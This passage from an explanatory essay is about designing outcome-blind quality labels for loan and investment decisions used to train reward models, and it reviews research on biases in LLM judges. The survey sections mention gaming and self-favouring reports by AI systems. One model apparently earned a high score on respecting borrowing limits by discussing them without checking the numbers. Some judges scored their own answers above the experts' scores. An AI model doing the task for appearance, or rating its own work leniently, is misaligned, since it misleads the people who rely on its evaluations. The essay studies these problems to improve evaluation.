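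*How do studies assess the preventability of readmissions?* recommends that medical reviewers use scales with intermediate levels rather than yes-or-no judgments, because most hospital readmissions have several causes. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard, recommends that researchers describe the scale, its origin and the wording of its ratings. On a lending scale, a 5 could mean that a careful officer might reasonably have decided either way. Neither recommendation is evidence that a particular scale reduces outcome bias.

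The rubric below asks raters for both a probability estimate and a quality score. An estimated default risk of 5% has a definite meaning, and the bank can later check many such estimates against actual defaults. It can also combine the estimate with its own figures for gains and losses, so raters don't need to agree on how much profit justifies a risk. But an estimate doesn't show whether the loan officer read the file. A quality score can take that into account, although no later result can show that a 7 should have been a 6.

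### A label for the $100,000 loan

The file contains three years of accounts, a clean credit history, bank statements showing three weeks of cash, and a list of confirmed orders. Two raters read these documents and estimate the default risk before they see the officer's reasons, so that they don't simply copy the officer's 5%. For a default risk p, the expected profit is

$12,000 − $72,000 × p

The first rater estimates 4%, which implies an expected profit of $9,120. The second is more worried about the cash and estimates 9%, which implies $5,520. Both expected profits are positive, so both raters support the approval.

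The bank has decided in advance that a break-even approval gets 5 points for the choice, with one point more or less for each $2,400 of expected profit or loss. The score for approving is therefore 10 − 30p, with a minimum of zero. The raters then read the officer's reasons and score the other two criteria directly.

| Criterion | Weight | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, from the default estimate | 50% | 8.8 | 7.3 |
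| Use of the evidence in the file | 30% | 8 | 6 |
| Reasons, including alternatives such as a smaller loan | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted score | | 8.4 | 7.05 |

The label is the average, about 7.7, and it doesn't change if the firm defaults. With the same estimates, a refusal would score 30p for the choice, so its label would be about 4.7 if it were equally well argued.

Suppose both raters find the page of missed payments that the officer skipped, and they put the risk at 25%. The officer's choice then scores 2.5. If the raters give 2 for use of the evidence and 4 for the reasons, the label is about 2.7, even if the firm repays in full.

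The weights are a judgment not based on any experiment. For example, they would give 6.25 to an approval with a 25% risk but perfect scores on the other criteria, although it loses money on average. The bank could cap the label at 4 whenever the choice would be unprofitable at the raters' average estimate. It should set this rule before collecting any labels.

Loans that could fail together need an extra question. For the house builders described earlier, a rater who considers only ordinary years would estimate a 1% risk. But half of them default in the one year in twenty when house prices collapse, so the long-run risk is

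0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.5%

which is above the break-even point of about 2.4% for those loans. Asking separately about ordinary and bad years makes this mistake less likely.

### A label for an investment memo

Suppose a memo recommends a share and states three possible returns over the next year: a 60% chance of gaining 20%, a 30% chance of losing 10%, and a 10% chance of losing 50%. The expected return is

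0.6 × 20% − 0.3 × 10% − 0.1 × 50% = 4%

and cash pays 3%, so the recommendation follows from the memo's own numbers. Raters also have to judge whether the evidence supports those numbers. The first rater accepts them. The second notices that the company must soon refinance a large debt, so this rater raises the chance of the worst result to 20% and lowers the chance of a gain to 50%. The expected return falls to −3%.

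Suppose the choice scores 5 if a rater expects the share to match cash, and gains or loses half a point for each percentage point the rater expects it to return above or below cash. The two raters' scores for the choice are then 5.5 and 2. If the first rater gives 7 for both evidence and reasons, and the second gives 5 for both, the same weights as before produce totals of 6.25 and 3.5, which average to a label of about 4.9. Both raters think a gain of 20% is the most likely single result, so this mediocre memo will probably look good a year later.

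The two raters also disagree enough that the bank should ask a third. If the memo recommends more than a small position, the raters should assess the effect on the whole portfolio.

### Collecting the labels

**Single ratings or comparisons.** Raters can score each answer separately or choose the better of two. Choosing doesn't require raters to agree on what a 7 means, and the choices can train a Bradley–Terry reward model directly. But LLM judges seem to be more easily swayed by tone and length when they compare answers. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more confident, wordy or flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only about 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately.

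Judges were also better at recognising equally good answers when they scored each one separately. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues used four older open models and no financial tasks, so human credit officers or newer judges might do better. Separate scores also show the size of a difference, such as 7.7 against 4.7, while a comparison records only which answer won.

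**Experts or LLM judges.** Experienced lenders can spot an implausible sales forecast, but they are expensive and may remember how the period turned out. An LLM judge can score thousands of files cheaply, though its training text may also include how the period turned out. The bank could have experts label a few hundred files, compare an LLM judge's scores with theirs, and use the judge for the rest only if the scores are close. Having two experts label every file costs the most, so the bank might do this for only part of the sample.

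Some reviewers already know how the loan turned out, and asking them to ignore it would be easier than finding new ones. In *Can knowledgeable experts assess costs and outcomes as if they were ignorant?*, Dulsamphan, Juntama and colleagues (2023) gave 14 child neurologists three real epilepsy cases. They told some of the neurologists the results of a genetic test but asked them to work as if they didn't know. These neurologists' cost estimates did not differ significantly from those of the others, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a real difference. Dulsamphan and colleagues still recommend hiding the information, because this better reproduces the ignorance that experts would otherwise have to imagine. Fischhoff's finding that students couldn't set an ending aside when asked to is stronger evidence for hiding the result.

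The neurologists worked through each case one visit at a time. They ordered tests and received the patient's real results, or learned that none were available. A bank could let raters request documents in the same way, which would show what a careful officer might have asked for. This would take extra time, and a document may be available only because the bank collected it after the loan ran into trouble.

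Lawyers also use blind reviewers. Mondaq's *strategies to combat hindsight bias* advises lawyers defending doctors to show that their experts formed their opinions before learning the outcome. *Expert witness blinding strategies to mitigate bias in radiology malpractice cases*, by Itri, Fotenos and colleagues, reviews the research on blinding experts who testify about "missed" findings on scans. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* examines a different kind of blinding, in which an intermediary hires the expert, who doesn't know which side asked for the opinion. Its experiment, with 275 mock jurors, tested whether such experts are more persuasive, not whether they are more accurate. A bank could also use an intermediary, so that raters don't know whether a manager or the officer under review requested the rating.

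### Locking the labels before revealing results

Once the raters finish, the bank should date their estimates, scores and supporting quotations and save them in a form that nobody can edit. If a rater later finds a mistake, such as a misread figure, the bank should put the correction and the reason for it in a separate record.

In the Norwegian study, two obstetricians judged the care without knowing which babies had died. They then met two authors who did know, and all four agreed on final verdicts. They judged the care suboptimal in 7 of the 19 births that ended in death and 2 of the 29 others. The difference may be real, but the two authors' knowledge of the deaths may also have influenced the verdicts. Publishing the blind judgments separately would have shown whether the meeting changed them.

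After locking the labels, the bank can use the results to check the raters as a group. If their estimates of default risk for 1,000 loans average 6.5%, the bank should expect about 65 defaults, and if the loans are independent, the total should usually fall between 50 and 80. A total of 110 would suggest that the raters were too optimistic or that a recession hit many borrowers at once. If the bank concludes the raters were too optimistic, it can raise all the estimates by the same rule and recalculate every label. Lowering only the labels of the 110 loans that defaulted would reintroduce outcome bias.

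### Testing whether the blinding worked

After giving their labels, raters should say whether they recognised the borrower and how likely they think it is that this loan defaulted. Bjellmo and colleagues asked their blind reviewers to predict whether each baby had died, but didn't report how accurate the predictions were.

In a random sample with 5% defaults, a rater who always guesses "repaid" is right 95% of the time, so the share of correct guesses is a poor test. AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier for credit models, is a better one. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5, but blind raters should score higher because a good file contains evidence about risk. The bank can estimate how much higher by fitting a statistical model to other loans, using only information from before the decision.

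Suppose the statistical model has an AUC of 0.72 on a sample of 60 defaulted and 240 repaid loans. An AUC of 0.74 for the raters would give no sign of a leak. An AUC of 0.85 would exceed the model's by more than the margin of error, which is about 0.06 to 0.08 with this many loans. That could indicate a leak, but the raters might also have understood letters and order books that the model couldn't use, so the bank should ask them which passage led to each guess. A worried letter that a supplier sent before the decision date is legitimate evidence, but a reference to a repayment plan agreed a year later is a leak. New loans provide a cleaner benchmark because raters can label them before any result exists, but the bank has to wait for the results to calculate the AUC.

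A second test measures how much bias the blinding prevented. The bank randomly assigns some raters to label the same files with the true result attached, and keeps their labels out of the training data. The results might look like this:

| Average label (invented data) | Blind raters | Raters who saw the result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that were repaid | 7.1 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| Loans that defaulted | 6.4 | 4.9 | −1.5 |
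| Gap | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Blind raters also scored the defaulted loans 0.7 points lower, a gap that reflects the decisions themselves, because careless approvals default more often. Showing the result widened the gap by 1.7 points. A small part of that increase could be legitimate, since learning of a default can correct a rater's reading of the file. But the correction of 0.7 percentage points in the earlier example would lower a label under this rubric by only about 0.1 points.

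If the difference between two raters' scores for the same file has a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 defaulted and 100 repaid loans would be enough to measure the extra gap to within about 0.55 points. The bank would need fewer cases if it invented the loans, because it could write both endings for each one, as in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*. But short cases may understate the problem. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, a paper on emergency medicine, suggests that a fuller record may increase hindsight bias by giving reviewers more details that seem to confirm a bad outcome.

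If the extra gap is close to zero for a particular group of raters and type of loan, the bank can reasonably decide that hiding the results isn't worth the cost.

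## Errors that remain in outcome-blind labels

Raters who don't know how a loan turned out can still prefer a memo because it is long, neatly formatted or argued the way bankers usually argue. More labels won't fix this, because a preference that every rater shares doesn't average out.

The most direct evidence on investments comes from *ValueBlindBench*, an April 2026 preprint by researchers at Blossom AI. They had LLM judges score the reasons for trades before any returns were known.

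### Scoring trades before the returns arrive

The researchers gave four language models an hour of one-minute cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio, and the portfolio's numerical limits, such as those on borrowing. They removed dates and other clues to the period. In each decision cycle, a model chose a few trades and explained them. Each model completed 50 ordinary cycles from each of five market periods, for a total of 1,000 across the four models.

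Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The researchers also added 100 adversarial cycles to try to fool these judges. Fifty had long, confident explanations that were wrong, and the other 50 had correct explanations of at most 60 tokens that included at least three facts from the data and expressed no doubt.

To measure agreement, the researchers used a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

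κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each approve 90% of memos at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Actual agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, in the quadratic form used here, counts the square of the difference:

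κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if scores are paired at random)

Suppose two judges give the same score to 60% of memos, differ by one point on 30% and differ by two points on 10%. The average squared difference is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7. If pairing their scores at random would give an average of 2.5, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.7 / 2.5 = 0.72.

Weighted kappa also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose that on another criterion each judge gives half the memos a 4 and half a 5, and they again agree on 60%. The average squared difference is 0.4 and random pairing would give 0.5, so weighted kappa is 0.20. A low value can therefore mean that the judges hardly distinguish between memos, even if they never differ by more than a point.

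Before collecting any data, the researchers decided to publish a ranking only if the average weighted kappa across the three pairs of judges was at least 0.4. If it was between 0.2 and 0.4, they would report only a problem with the method, and if it was below 0.2, they would stop. They applied the same thresholds to each criterion.

| Criterion | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Coherence of the trades | 0.935 |
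| Fit with the level of risk | 0.883 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.791 |
| Position sizing | 0.763 |
| Use of information | 0.604 |
| Awareness of constraints | 0.202 |
| Overall score | 0.717 |

The overall figure easily passes despite the weak result on constraints, whose 95% interval runs from 0.179 to 0.226. A bank would care a great deal about this criterion, because a clever trade that breaks a borrowing limit is still a bad decision.

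Vague wording seems to be part of the problem. The researchers rewrote the criterion so that a score of 5 required explicit arithmetic comparing cash, position and borrowing with their limits. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 explanations, the average fell by 0.42 points and the scores spread out more. Claude, which had ranked first on this criterion, fell behind Alibaba's Qwen3. Claude may have earned its earlier lead by discussing the limits without checking the numbers. Only one judge used the new wording, so the test can't show whether the wording improved agreement between judges.

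### Correct explanations that scored badly

The ordinary explanations averaged 4.35. The long, wrong ones averaged 1.44, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length and confidence. But the short, correct ones averaged 1.54, only 0.10 above the long, wrong ones. A reward model trained on these scores would barely learn to distinguish short, correct explanations from long, confident, wrong ones.

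The researchers attribute the penalty to a threshold near 60 tokens, but length doesn't seem to explain all of it. In their data, about 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were under 60 tokens, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009.

Some of the penalty may have been fair. The short explanations expressed no doubt, so they could deserve a low score for handling uncertainty. But the six criteria count equally, and falling from 5 to 1 on one of them lowers the overall score by 4 / 6, or 0.67 points. The short explanations lost 2.81 points, so they must have scored lower on at least five of the six criteria.

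Other research on length gives mixed results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general questions and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's choice (below 0.011 for every judge). Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version more often, by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version more often, by 12 points.

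Formatting had a larger effect. When Soumik presented the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points, four of the five judges favoured the formatted version by 40 to 76 percentage points. GPT-4o favoured it by 10 points. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, but on a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges.

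Putting every memo into the same plain layout before scoring would remove much of this effect. To check what remains, a bank could have someone rewrite a memo in half the words without dropping any facts, and separately change one important fact in the original. The shorter version should score about the same as the original, while the changed fact should clearly alter the score. The Blossom AI researchers propose similar tests but haven't run them.

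Their experiment has other limits. The most important is that weighted kappa measures whether judges agree, not whether they are right. An hour of cryptocurrency prices is also very different from a company's accounts, and no human experts scored the explanations. All three judges also wrote some of the explanations, although Claude's still ranked first without Claude's own scores.

### Agreement without accuracy

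A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. When Norman and colleagues repeated comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gave nearly the same verdicts. But it favoured the answer in one position on the page about 62% of the time, although every answer appeared in both positions.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, their answer matched that majority view 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have matched it almost every time they all agreed.

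The formula used earlier for correlated defaults also applies to judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three were worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

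Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted answers, which would reveal mistakes the judges share. Such checks are easier for some parts of a financial decision than for others.

### Checking against an expert's answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, show how much a trusted answer can help an LLM judge. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. In one test, LLM judges had to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

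| | No reference answer | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and it did worse when given its own wrong answer as a reference. Giving it an expert's answer largely fixed this. Correct answers from a model also helped. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.61 with its verified answers as references, compared with 0.69 with experts' answers and 0.46 with no reference.

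The models date from 2024, and newer judges can probably answer more of these questions themselves. They will still face some that they can't.

An expert can supply correct answers to many smaller questions about a loan file, even though no expert can give the one correct answer to whether the bank should make the loan. The model's memo on Microsoft, described earlier, put the share price at 47 times yearly earnings. A judge who had the correct figure of about 33 would have been much more likely to notice the error.

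### Merchant risk, experts and transaction data

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Visa compared LLM judges with experts and real results. They asked five models to describe five levels of risk for businesses that accept card payments, and to name three types of business at each level. The models then scored one another's answers and their own out of 10. Twenty-six experts from the payments industry scored the models' answers on the same scale, without knowing which model had written each one.

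The LLM judges' scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts' on average, and hiding the models' names lowered the gap only slightly, to 0.43. The leniency varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 1.14 points above the experts' average, while GPT-5.1's score for its own work was almost identical to theirs. Even uniform leniency would affect a bank that accepts every memo scored above 7, though it wouldn't affect a reward model trained on comparisons.

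Wang and colleagues also compared each model's risk levels with data on fraud, disputed payments and refunds from 2021 to 2024. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Experts' average score | Correlation with transaction data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 0.69 |
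| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 0.49 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their scoring method captures real differences in quality. The table partly supports this, because the same model comes first in both columns and the same model comes last, but the experts ranked GPT-5.1 second and it came fourth in the data. The two rankings correlate at 0.70, and two random rankings of five models would match at least that well about 12% of the time. Each model named only 15 types of business, so even the gap between 0.77 and 0.56 could be chance. The data can also be used only to check where the models placed each type of business, not whether the judges scored individual explanations correctly.

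### Using results without rewarding luck

A bank can run a larger check of this kind on its own labels. It locks the labels, groups the loans by what the raters wrote, and then compares the groups' results.

In the invented example below, raters estimated the default risk of 2,500 approved loans, each with the same stakes as the $100,000 loan. The usual range is where the number of defaults should fall 95% of the time if the estimates are right and the loans are independent.

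| Raters' average estimate | Loans | Expected defaults | Usual range | Actual defaults | Expected profit per loan | Actual profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 11–29 | 21 | $10,560 | $10,488 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 60 | 45–75 | 63 | $7,680 | $7,464 |
| 12% | 500 | 60 | 46–74 | 95 | $3,360 | −$1,680 |

In the table, the loans that raters considered safer earned more, so the raters ranked the groups correctly. Their probabilities of default also matched the actual rates in the first two groups. In the third, however, 19% of the loans defaulted instead of the predicted 12%, and lending that the raters had supported lost money.

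Raters need to be checked both for calibration and for whether they can tell safe loans from risky ones. A rater who gave every loan the overall default rate of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated on average but would rate safe and risky loans the same.

The 35 extra defaults might still be bad luck. If each pair of loans has a default correlation of 0.01, the usual range for the third group widens to about 25–95, and the actual result is at the edge of that range. The bank should look for the same pattern in another year or region before changing any labels.

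If the pattern holds, the bank should raise the estimates for the whole group, including the 405 loans that were repaid. Under the rubric in the previous section, approving a loan scores 10 − 30p, where p is the estimated default risk. For a typical loan in the third group, the score falls from 6.4 to 4.3, below the break-even score of 5.

**Correcting each loan by its own result** would look more precise, but it would bring back outcome bias. A repaid loan would be treated as having had no risk and score 10. A defaulted loan would be treated as certain to fail and score the minimum of zero. The average score for approving loans in the third group would be

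0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 0 = 8.1

so a model would learn to approve loans that lose an average of $1,680 each.

A gentler version has the same flaw. If the bank takes two points off the score of each defaulted loan and leaves the other scores unchanged, the average falls only from 6.4 to about 6.0, so approving still looks like the right choice.

Very small groups cause nearly the same problem. One additional default in a group of 500 raises the default rate by 0.2 percentage points and lowers the score for the choice by 0.06. In a group of 10, it raises the rate by 10 percentage points and lowers the score by 3. The bank can calculate the correction from half of the loans and apply it to the other half, so that no loan's result affects its own label.

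Pooled results can also show whether polished writing sways raters. Suppose raters estimate an average default risk of 6% both for 1,000 loans with elegant memos and for 1,000 with plain ones. If 90 of the loans with elegant memos default and only 62 of the others do, the raters probably trusted the elegant memos too much. Officers may write more carefully when a loan is risky, but the raters' estimates should have reflected that extra risk.

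### When every expert makes the same mistake

Blind labels could entrench whatever experts already believe, which is a serious objection to using them. If credit officers all wrongly distrust borrowers with little cash, as in the earlier example, a model trained on their labels will learn to refuse good loans. For a related reason, the Blossom AI researchers do not treat expert judgments as the truth. Experts may also reward polished memos or share their institutions' habits.

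Pooled results correct raters' mistaken beliefs about risk better than results shown one at a time, because they are harder to explain away. An officer who already distrusts thin cash may take each default as proof and dismiss each repayment as luck. Suppose that raters give 1,000 approved firms with thin cash an average default risk of 12%. If they are right, about 120 firms should default, and the number should usually fall between 100 and 140. If only 60 default, and the same thing happens in other years, the bank has good evidence that its raters overestimate the risk. It can then lower the risk estimates for all such firms and rewrite the rubric.

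This answers much of the objection, but only for mistakes that show up in the data. If the officers' belief leads the bank to refuse every firm with little cash, the bank has no results from those firms to compare, and it would need to approve some of them at random to get any. A shared mistake about a rare crash could also go unnoticed for decades.

A bank will also miss a labeling error if nobody thinks to check for it. But if it compares 20 groups at the 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if its raters are perfectly calibrated, so it should confirm any surprising result on new loans.

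The reply is weaker for investments, where a shared mistake costing 2% a year could take decades to detect, and the market might change in the meantime. A bank could check a belief about low cash reserves against thousands of loan repayments, but a belief about which companies make good investments may have to rest on expert judgment for much longer.
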